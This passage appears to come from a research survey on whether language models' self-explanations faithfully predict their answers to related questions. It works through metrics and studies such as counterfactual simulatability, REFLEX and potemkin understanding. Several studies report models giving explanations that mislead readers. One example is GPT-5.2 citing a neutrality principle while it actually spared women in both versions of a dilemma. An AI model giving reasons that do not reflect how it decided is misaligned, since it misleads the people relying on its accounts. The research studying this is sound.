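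$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'')$$

Chen and colleagues tried three similarity measures. The simplest is Jaccard similarity, which ignores common words such as "is" and "to" and divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both.

The following set is an illustration. The pork belly question and its answers come from the paper, and the rest is invented.

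| Related question | Reader expects | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | yes | no |
| Is it hard to find pork sausages in Casablanca? | yes | yes |
| Is bacon popular in Morocco? | no | no |
| Is it hard to find couscous in Casablanca? | can't tell | not counted |

The explanation has no bearing on couscous, so that question drops out. Of the other three, the reader predicted two correctly. The pork belly and pork sausage questions share four of their six different words ("hard", "find", "pork" and "Casablanca"), which gives a similarity of 2/3. The bacon question shares no words with either. Therefore

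$$\text{precision} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67, \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \frac{2/3 + 0 + 0}{3} = \frac{7}{9} \approx 0.78$$

If the bacon question had been about finding pork chops in Casablanca, all three pairs would have had a similarity of 2/3 and generality would have fallen to 1/3. A reader may learn little about the model from an explanation with high precision if it implies answers only to near-copies of the original question.

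People can disagree about whether an explanation predicts a model's answer to another question. In one of the paper's examples, a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought they could predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" from this, since the model would compare lifespans again. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation doesn't include the lifespan of turtles or sharks. The researchers therefore told annotators to predict an answer only if the explanation entails it, using common sense to fill any gaps. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails a yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores.

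This rule can count a consistent model as inconsistent. A model that doesn't believe pigs are omnivores could answer no about pigs and still apply its claim about omnivores correctly. Chen and colleagues accept this limitation because checking what the model knows for every question would take too long.

### What the first test found

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading models of early 2023, on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and the Stanford Human Preference dataset asks which of two replies to a post people preferred. Each explanation came with ten related questions on StrategyQA and six on the preference task. People predicted the model's answers on StrategyQA, while GPT-4 predicted them on the preference task, where it agreed with human annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other.

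| Precision (%) | GPT-3.5, explains first | GPT-3.5, explains after | GPT-4, explains first | GPT-4, explains after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Human preference | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Precision on StrategyQA was therefore about 80% on average, when tossing a coin would give 50%. On one question in five that the explanation seemed to settle, the model gave the other answer. Explaining first made little difference. Averaged over the two models, it lowered precision by 1.2 points on StrategyQA and raised it by 1.3 on the preference task. (The paper's text gives these two differences the other way round from its table.)

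To check that the test could detect a bad explanation, the researchers took StrategyQA questions that a model had answered correctly and made it defend the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Since this is below 50%, a reader would have predicted the model's answers to other questions better by assuming the opposite of what the explanation implied.

Convincing explanations were no more predictive than unconvincing ones. The researchers compared four explanations of each answer and found a correlation of only 0.012 between precision and human ratings of plausibility. They argue that noisy ratings can't account for this, because different people's ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of 0.388. But precision is also noisy, because annotators could predict an answer for only about 59% of the related questions, or roughly six per explanation. If the true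 precision is 80%, chance will typically shift a measurement based on six questions by about 16 percentage points. That noise could have hidden a modest link between precision and plausibility.

### How much the explanation adds

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret because the reader might have predicted just as well without the explanation. The tested models answered 75.9% of the StrategyQA questions correctly, so someone who knew the right answers and assumed that the models did too would have correctly predicted 75.9% of their answers to those questions without reading the explanations. The related questions may have been easier or harder, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they are close enough to make this a concern.

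Researchers can settle it by having a predictor guess twice, with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all released in 2025. If $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ their accuracy with them, the gain is $A_1 - A_0$. The researchers divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

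$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The related questions came from existing datasets rather than a language model. Six of the datasets contained records, most of them about real people such as heart patients and bank customers, though the employee records were synthetic. The tested model gave a verdict on each record, for example whether the patient had heart disease. A related question was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two details. The seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs, for a total of 7,000. Five language models, four of which were also among the 18 tested, acted as predictors. They always saw the original record and the tested model's answer to it, whether or not they saw the explanation.

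For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. That is 9.6 of a possible 27.5 points, or a normalised gain of about 35%. The table gives the normalised gain for five of the models, along with the share of pairs for which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
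|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped for every model. The gain was lowest for the smallest models, but above a modest size it did not clearly increase with size. The highest normalised gain, 36.5%, was for the small Gemma 3 4B.

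Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors, after reading it, wrongly predict the model's answer to the related question. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car with failed brakes should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so it spared the women both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

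The principle misled every predictor here, but the definition doesn't require predictors to have been right before they read the explanation. They might have got some of the questions in the 6% to 15% wrong anyway, so the share of explanations that actively misled them could be lower.

Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. The researchers asked Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B the same questions many times. A predictor who always named each model's most common answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen and 91.0% for Gemma. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%.

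The normalised gain also varied widely between subjects. Across all models, it was 42.8% on diabetes records but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas. On those dilemmas, the explanations of all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse, by as much as 30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

### Why people gained less

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a much smaller gain when people made the predictions. They gave 28 volunteers 50 StrategyQA questions that GPT-4 had answered, each with seven related questions written in different ways. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the related questions before and after seeing its explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

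Most of that confidence was unjustified. The researchers describe volunteers who predicted correctly, then changed their minds because of a persuasive detail in an explanation. One decided that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The researchers don't count how many explanations misled the volunteers.

The same kind of explanation seemed to help language models far more than it helped the volunteers. In this study, GPT-3.5's predictions improved by about 30 points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15. But the models, unlike the volunteers, could decline to guess, and the researchers counted that as a wrong prediction. Much of the improvement came from the models declining less often.

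For example, when GPT-4 wrote both the step-by-step explanations and the related questions, GPT-4.1 guessed on 76.8% of the questions without seeing the explanations and got 86.0% of those guesses right. With the explanations, it guessed on 91.9% and got 88.1% right. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its accuracy would have risen from about 78% to 85%. That 7-point gain is well within the 4 to 11 points that Mayne and colleagues report for their models.

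The volunteers' 63.4% also isn't directly comparable to the 80% precision in the 2023 test, because the volunteers had to answer every question, while Chen and colleagues left out the ones that the explanation didn't settle, about 41% of the total. A reader who was right on 80% of the settled questions and guessed on the rest would score about 68%.

How much the explanations helped also depended on the kind of related question. When language models had written the questions freely, the volunteers' accuracy barely changed or fell slightly. Hong and Roth also made controlled changes, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, turning "all" into "some", or adding a fact, and accuracy on these questions rose by 2 to 6 points. Another type of question reversed an assumption. For example, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace bowling pins, partly because they have the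 wrong shape, and the related question asked whether they could if someone remade them to a pin's specifications. On questions of this type, the volunteers were right only 36% of the time before they read the explanations and 40% after, although an explanation that gives the shape as a reason ought to help with the question about the Oscars.

None of this fully explains why people gained 2 points while GPT-4.1 gained about 7. The human sample was small, and explanations may be more useful to another language model, which can apply a long list of stated considerations more reliably than a person can. GPT-4.1 is therefore a doubtful substitute for a human reader. The language-model predictors agreed with the volunteers on only about 60% of the yes-or-no predictions.

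### When reasoning first helped

Whether the model explained before or after answering made little difference on StrategyQA, but it made a large difference in a later study with a different task, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). The study used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the model was supposed to say so. GPT-5-mini predicted the answers of three small and fairly old models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

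The researchers also tried explanations that the models hadn't written. A program changed parts of the passage to find which sentences and words most affected the model's answer, then inserted those sentences and words into a fixed template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
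| Most influential sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| Model's reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| Most influential word, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning probably helps prediction so much because two questions about one passage often depend on the same facts. In a published example, the model noted in its reasoning that the passage discusses an Office of Western Medicine but not an Office of Eastern Medicine. The related question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. GPT-5-mini guessed a date when it didn't have the reasoning, but it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer once it had the reasoning, which came close to stating this.

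Reading the reasoning could also make predictions worse. GPT-5-mini first correctly predicted that the model would name El Temür when asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. After reading reasoning that mentioned El Temür as the supposed killer of someone else, GPT-5-mini wrongly predicted that the model would give no answer.

Records of patients or employees don't overlap in this way. To predict a model's verdict on a new patient, it helps to know which details decided the last verdict and how much each counted. A short reason may make that clearer than long reasoning does. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanation written for the user improved predictions more than the preceding thinking, which was over five times as long. The two results are compatible if long reasoning is useful mainly for the facts it contains, and short explanations for the criteria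 they pick out.

### Knowledge of the model or of the subject

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers even if it contains nothing specific to that model. A doctor who had never seen the model could explain why a patient with those test results probably has heart disease. Someone who read her explanation would learn which results matter, and might then better predict how any competent model would judge the next patient.

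Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The predictors then saw a sensible argument for that answer, but not the original model's own. The table shows the normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
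| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the gain didn't depend on which model had written the explanation. The rest was small but too consistent to be due to chance.

Stronger predictors also gained less from explanations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 5 points, while the three weaker predictors gained 11 or 12, as we would expect if explanations partly supply an understanding of the subject that stronger predictors already have. Explanations also reduced an error that was not specific to the tested model, which was predicting too often that a changed record would change the verdict. Among pairs where the verdict stayed the same, predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them.

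Results were similar on the passage questions. Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information about the model.

In a related test, Pal and colleagues gave one reasoning model's thinking to other models and asked them the same question. On medical calculations, GPT-OSS-20B got 43% right with its own reasoning but only 24% with reasoning from a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model. That weaker model got 14% right by itself and 34% with reasoning from QwQ-32B. The reasoning raised or lowered the accuracy of models that hadn't written it, so its content accounted for much of its effect.

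People also tended to prefer the kinds of reasoning that led different models to the same answer. This finding comes from 15 participants and four sources of reasoning, but it suggests why a plausible explanation can fail to predict the other answers of the model that wrote it. Readers may find an explanation plausible because its argument would persuade anyone, and such an argument gives them little reason to expect one model to answer differently from another.

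Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence that the model has privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks. A model that thinks before it answers could get this information by rereading its thinking. But the Gemma 3 models don't think before they answer, and their own explanations were still slightly better, by 1.7 points.

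In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave the company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time there, while Claude's emphasised a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the record to give the employee more education and more years at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors got the tested model's answer right after reading its own explanation and wrong after reading the other model's.

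This result can be explained without assuming that each model knew how it had reached its verdict. GPT-5.2 may have a general tendency to treat a short stay as a warning sign, which would affect both its verdicts and the reasons it gives for them, even if it had no information about how it reached this particular verdict. The shoppers who credited their choice of stockings to the fabric were also applying a general theory. If a shopper's theory had been peculiar to her and had guided her other purchases, her explanation would have predicted those purchases better than a stranger's, even if she had no insight into the choice she had just made.

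A stricter comparison would first show the other model a few hundred of the tested model's verdicts. The other model might then explain them better than the tested model does. In these experiments, it only had to have given the same answer as the tested model to one question.

### Asking the model for the change

Researchers can also ask a model to write the related question. For example, after the model judges that a patient described to it has heart disease, they ask it to edit the description so that its verdict would change. They then show it the edited description in a new conversation to see whether the verdict changes. This tests the model's knowledge of its own behaviour more directly, because no reader has to interpret an explanation.

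In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that when models were asked to edit a case so that their own verdict would change, they usually succeeded, but with far larger edits than they needed. Turning a sick patient into a perfectly healthy one, for example, is easy and shows almost nothing about which details mattered. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models typically changed too little and their verdict stayed the same.

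A model can therefore know roughly which way an input would have to change to alter its answer, but not by how much. Similarly, an explanation such as "her blood pressure is high" lets a reader predict the verdict for a patient with very low blood pressure, but not for one whose pressure is slightly lower than hers.

### What prediction can show about belief

If believing something means tending to answer and act in certain ways, asking related questions is a natural way to test whether a model believes its reasons. A model that says pork is hard to find in Casablanca behaves as though it believes this if its answers about sausages, restaurants and supermarkets there fit the claim. The questions need to be varied, because consistent answers about three cuts of pork could come from a habit of wording. The claim also has to help a reader predict the answers. If the reader would have expected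 the same answers without it, those answers are weak evidence that the stated reason influenced them.

The models' stated confidence gives some further support. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations improved predictions by 16.8 points when it had expressed high confidence in its answer and by 8.9 points when it had expressed medium confidence. The other proprietary models showed the same pattern. Across all 18 models, however, high-confidence answers were right no more often than medium-confidence ones (57% against 58%). Confidence was a better guide to whether a model would apply its reasons again than to whether its answer was true, as can also happen with people's strongly held opinions.

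A failed prediction is weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't believe its explanation. The model may have different background knowledge from the reader, as with the pigs, or its explanation may be honest but uninformative. In one dilemma where five people would die either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". If that was true, no reader could have used the explanation to predict the model's next choice, and it would have earned no credit on the test despite being one of the most candid in the study.

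Successful predictions are also limited evidence that the stated reason drove the decision, because a model can be predictable even when its reason is wrong. Suppose a model says that an employee will leave because of her low salary, when it really relied on her junior position. Junior staff usually have low salaries, so a reader who goes by salary will predict most of the model's verdicts correctly. To tell the two reasons apart, researchers would need to ask about an executive with a low salary. Mayne and colleagues deliberately avoided such records, because that combination doesn't occur in the dataset. Using realistic records makes the test fairer to the model, but less able to separate reasons that usually occur together.

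## Does a model stand by its reasons when asked about them directly?

Asking a model related questions tests its reason indirectly, because someone has to work out what the reason implies for each question. A more direct test is to ask the model, in a fresh conversation, whether the sentence it gave as its reason is true. For WT5's explanation of its label for "A man is on a motorbike", the question would be "Is a dirt bike a motorbike?"

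The conversation has to be fresh because a model that can see its earlier explanation may agree with it for that reason alone. It also helps to ask, in another fresh conversation, whether a dirt bike is *not* a motorbike. A model with a settled view should say yes to one question and no to the other. If it says yes to both, it may just be biased towards yes, as some models were when Arcuschin and colleagues asked comparison questions in both directions. Repeating each question a few times reduces the effect of chance.

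All this tests only the claim about the world, since neither question mentions the caption, the hypothesis or the label.

### A system that checks its own premises

In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) define a model as believing a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true. They built a question-answering system, also called Entailer, that looks for reasons it believes by this definition.

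Given a multiple-choice question, Entailer turns every option into a statement and looks for premises that would prove it. A single network, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, does three jobs. It writes candidate premises, scores how likely each one is to be true, and scores whether the premises would establish the statement if they were true. The score of a one-step proof is the product

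$$s_r(H) = \Big(\prod_i s_d(p_i)\Big)\, s_e(P \vdash H)$$

where $H$ is the statement, $s_d(p_i)$ is the network's confidence in premise $p_i$, and $s_e(P \vdash H)$ is its confidence that the premises together entail $H$. For "A paperclip is made of metal", the network proposed the premises "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal". It gave the first premise 0.995 and the inference 0.998. If it gave the other premise 0.99 (an invented figure), the proof would score $0.995 \times 0.99 \times 0.998 \approx 0.98$.

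Entailer can also try to prove a premise, but it keeps the longer proof only if that raises the score. This helps most when the network is uncertain about a statement but has high confidence in the facts that support it. For example, it was uncertain whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but had high confidence that armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity.

Without the checking step, the network would generate a justification for almost anything. When Tafjord and colleagues had an early version prove wrong answers, its proof that a rabbit has six legs was that rabbits are animals and animals have six legs. They had crowd workers label thousands of such premises as true or false, then trained the network on the labels. A "yes" from Entailer therefore partly reflects training on what people call true.

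The best version of Entailer was right 75.2% and 75.4% of the time on two sets of questions. The same network scored 75.2% and 74.1% when it judged the options without a proof, so checking the reasons did not lower accuracy. Six people then compared 100 of Entailer's proofs with explanations from Macaw, an earlier system that doesn't check its explanations in this way. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and in 34% of Macaw's explanations. They also judged about 90% of Entailer's premises to be correct.

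Those 100 proofs all supported correct answers, but a model can also stand firmly by a reason that is false or empty. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong although the network had answered them correctly without a proof. In a third of them, the error came from a false belief, such as that plants grow closer together as water becomes scarcer. In a fifth, the proof did little more than repeat the conclusion.

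Entailer's proofs are the real reasons for its answers, but only because a program outside the network picks the option with the best proof. Tafjord and colleagues also tried a version that picked the option with the highest confidence, whether from a proof or from the network's direct judgement. In that version, the chosen answer wasn't the one with the best proof on 16.8% of one set of questions and 14.2% of the other. The direct judgement decided those answers, regardless of what the network affirmed about the premises.

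### The cheapest way to remove a contradiction

Entailer scores each proof separately, so two proofs can rest on contradictory statements. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that the network sometimes rates both statements as true. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) used the same network but linked its statements together. In the paper's opening example, a model rates as true both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, with higher confidence for spiders.

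The REFLEX system has the network write premises for every answer option, premises for those premises, and the negation of each statement. The resulting graph averages over 350 nodes per question. The network labels every statement true or false and gives its confidence. Under the rules connecting the statements, true premises should have a true conclusion, a statement and its negation should have opposite labels, and one answer option should be right.

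A program called a MaxSAT solver then looks for the set of labels with the lowest total cost. Changing one of the network's labels costs the network's confidence in that label, $c_s$, and breaking a rule costs the confidence in that rule, $c_r$:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{\text{changed labels}} c_s \;+ \sum_{\text{broken rules}} c_r$$

The four statements below come from one of the paper's examples, but the labels and costs are invented.

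| Statement | Network's label | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Heating ice will cause the ice to melt | true | 0.9 |
| B. Melting will result in a puddle | true | 0.8 |
| C. Heating ice will leave a puddle | false | 0.2 |
| D. Heating ice will not leave a puddle | true | 0.3 |

Suppose that breaking the rule "if A and B, then C" carries a penalty of 0.7, and giving C and D the same label carries a penalty of 1.1. The network labels A and B true but C false, which breaks the first rule. The solver can keep these labels or change some of them.

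| Labels changed | Cost of the changes | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| C and D | 0.5 | 0 | **0.5** |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The other eleven combinations all have penalties of at least 1.3, so the solver changes C and D, and the system answers that heating ice leaves a puddle. If the network had been surer of C and D, with penalties of 0.5 and 0.4, changing both would have had a total penalty of 0.9. The solver would then have minimized the penalty by keeping every label and discarding the rule, which amounts to rejecting the inference.

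In this scheme, the probability of a set of labels is proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. The repaired labels are therefore only $e^{0.2} \approx 1.2$ times as probable as the original ones, but the system reports them as its view without qualification.

Kassner and colleagues define consistency as the share of rules with premises labeled "true" that also have a conclusion labeled "true".

| Dataset | Consistency, network alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, network alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
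|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The solver is designed to satisfy these rules, so the rise in consistency is expected. But removing most of the contradictions changed accuracy by at most one point, so the most coherent set of statements was hardly closer to the truth than the original one. In one case, the network was highly confident that river deltas are water reservoirs and that a water reservoir can always provide fresh water. It had correctly labeled as false the statement that deltas can always provide fresh water, and the solver changed that label to true.

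The solver also leaves the network unchanged, so asking the network alone would produce the old contradictions again. Kassner and colleagues make no claim about how the network reasons. In their version of the ice example, the network's answers affirmed that heating ice melts it, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two facts entail that heating ice leaves a puddle, but denied the conclusion. The argument evidently hadn't determined that last answer.

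### Paraphrases and consequences

A model may answer yes to one wording of a statement and no to another. Tafjord et al. and Kassner et al. both mention a stricter definition of belief that also requires the model to affirm paraphrases of the statement and what follows from it. Hase, Kozareva et al. had already measured this consistency in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), using models of about 100 million parameters, which are tiny by today's standards.

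Hase and colleagues took their criteria from the philosophers Newen and Starzak, who define a belief as a state that carries information separately from any motive, can be combined with other information and with various motives, and has at least a minimal structure. The believer should also respond to new information, sort new beliefs into categories and show some logical consistency. Hase and colleagues treat all of these criteria as matters of degree, because a strict standard would exclude much of what people sincerely say.

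The paraphrase test used pairs such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" The models gave the same answer to both questions in 69.5% of pairs. Consistency was 91.8% when the model's original answer was correct and 61.4% when it was wrong. Much of the inconsistency probably came from guessing about facts the models didn't know. On a second dataset, where the models had to complete facts about people, overall consistency was 25.8%.

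For entailment, the pairs were statements such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When the models judged the first statement correctly, they also judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time. In reverse, a model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models followed this kind of inference only 16.5% of the time.

These two results conflict less than they seem to, because mostly the same contradictory pairs lower both scores. Suppose a model accepts the first statement in 100 pairs and rejects the second in 14 of them. It scores 86%. If it rejects both statements in another 3 pairs, it has rejected the second statement in 17 pairs and the first in only 3 of those, so it scores 18% on the reverse test. The reverse score is low mainly because it leaves out the 86 pairs in which the model accepted both statements.

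Hase and colleagues also edited the models' weights to change one answer at a time, then recorded which other answers changed. For 5% of the 10,444 claims in one set, the edit changed more than 390 other answers, and the researchers could see no reason why some claims were connected and others weren't. The models' answers were therefore far from orderly, although the crude editing method may have caused some of the disorder.

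Ward and colleagues gave a version of the entailment test to GPT, Claude and Mistral models, up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. For example, they asked separately whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings. When a model affirmed the first two, they scored its coherence by whether it also affirmed the third. Larger models tended to do somewhat better, but the most coherent was the older Claude Instant 1.2. The most accurate models were usually also the most coherent, which is partly unavoidable because a model that answers everything correctly can't contradict itself.

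Before testing, Ward and colleagues discarded 593 of the dataset's 1,289 test items as flawed. One discarded item had "A flower is a plant" labelled as never true. Hase and colleagues filtered the same dataset differently, so some of the incoherence they measured may have come from flawed items.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A model may also affirm a general statement and then fail to apply it. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme.

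They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages, and explain it by comparing models with people taking exams. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake.

Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. Write $f^*$ for the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ for all the interpretations that people might have. A smallest possible set of questions $S$ is a keystone if

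$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A person who answers every question in $S$ correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a model might have an interpretation outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, and could then answer them all correctly without understanding the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. They had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to say whether an example fitted the concept, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

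In a separate experiment, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and the researchers then asked it in a new query whether what it had written fit the concept. This is close to the re-asking test. The published scores for this experiment and the classification task are double the error rates, so a model that guesses at random scores 1. The table gives the error rates without doubling, and its first three columns cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

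| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

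The reasoning model o3-mini, which did not do the classifying, writing and editing tasks, disagreed with its own examples 1.5% of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues consider two possible causes of the errors. A model might have a wrong but stable idea of a concept, or conflicting ideas of it. They conclude that conflicting ideas partly explain the errors. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted themselves almost a third of the time. It fits DeepSeek R1 less well, since R1 made about as many errors as the others but almost always agreed with its own examples. Its errors may have come mostly from wrong but stable ideas, though the tasks were not identical.

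One objection is that a correct definition proves little even in people, because a student can memorize it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also require several correct classifications before a model passes the keystone test, and find that later performance is only modestly better. But they count a concept as understood only if the model then gets all ten further questions right. A model that was right 95% of the time would do so for only about 60% of concepts ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

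The tasks may also be hard for people who understand the concepts. The researchers reply with examples of errors that such people wouldn't make, but they report no human scores. Some labels are debatable, such as expert judgements of which psychological bias appears in a Reddit post.

In a further experiment, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded their own answers, with an average error rate of 31%. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because it misses cases in which the model accepts its own wrong answer. o3-mini had a higher error rate (33%) than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (18%), the reverse of their order in the test on their own examples, so the two experiments are very unlikely to measure the same kind of incoherence. The model had deliberately made some of the graded answers slightly wrong, so the result also depends on how well it can write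 subtle mistakes.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

A person who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain may carry an umbrella one day and not the next without having changed her mind. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for such inconsistency by treating a belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly. They ask whether one such number per case is enough to predict what a model will say and do about it.

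The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In one, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies among them, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

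Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three required an estimate of how likely the event was, one as a number, one as a choice among five ranges, and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 required a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no rule for deciding, and the other 12 covered four decision rules, each expressed in three ways.

For example, a prompt might offer a bet that gains $r$ points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. With a probability of disease $z$, the expected gain is

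$$zr - (1-z)$$

which is positive when $z > 1/(r+1)$. A bet that pays 4 points is therefore worth taking above a probability of 20%. The matching prompts told the model to screen anyone whose probability was at least 20%, or said that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A model that held one degree of belief and followed the instructions would decide the same way in all three.

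Smolin and Wilder assumed that the probability of a positive decision rises with the hidden degree of belief $z$:

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here $a_j = 1$ means the model's answer to decision $j$ is yes. The positive number $\beta_j$ measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and $\alpha_j$ sets the point at which yes becomes more likely than no.

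Suppose this point is 20%. If $\beta_j = 4$, a model whose degree of belief is 30% says yes about 90% of the time, and one whose degree of belief is 10% says yes about 4% of the time. If $\beta_j = 0.5$, those figures are 57% and 40%, so knowing the model's degree of belief would hardly help predict its decision.

The researchers fitted these numbers on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions alone and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

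The tests covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% by chance, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

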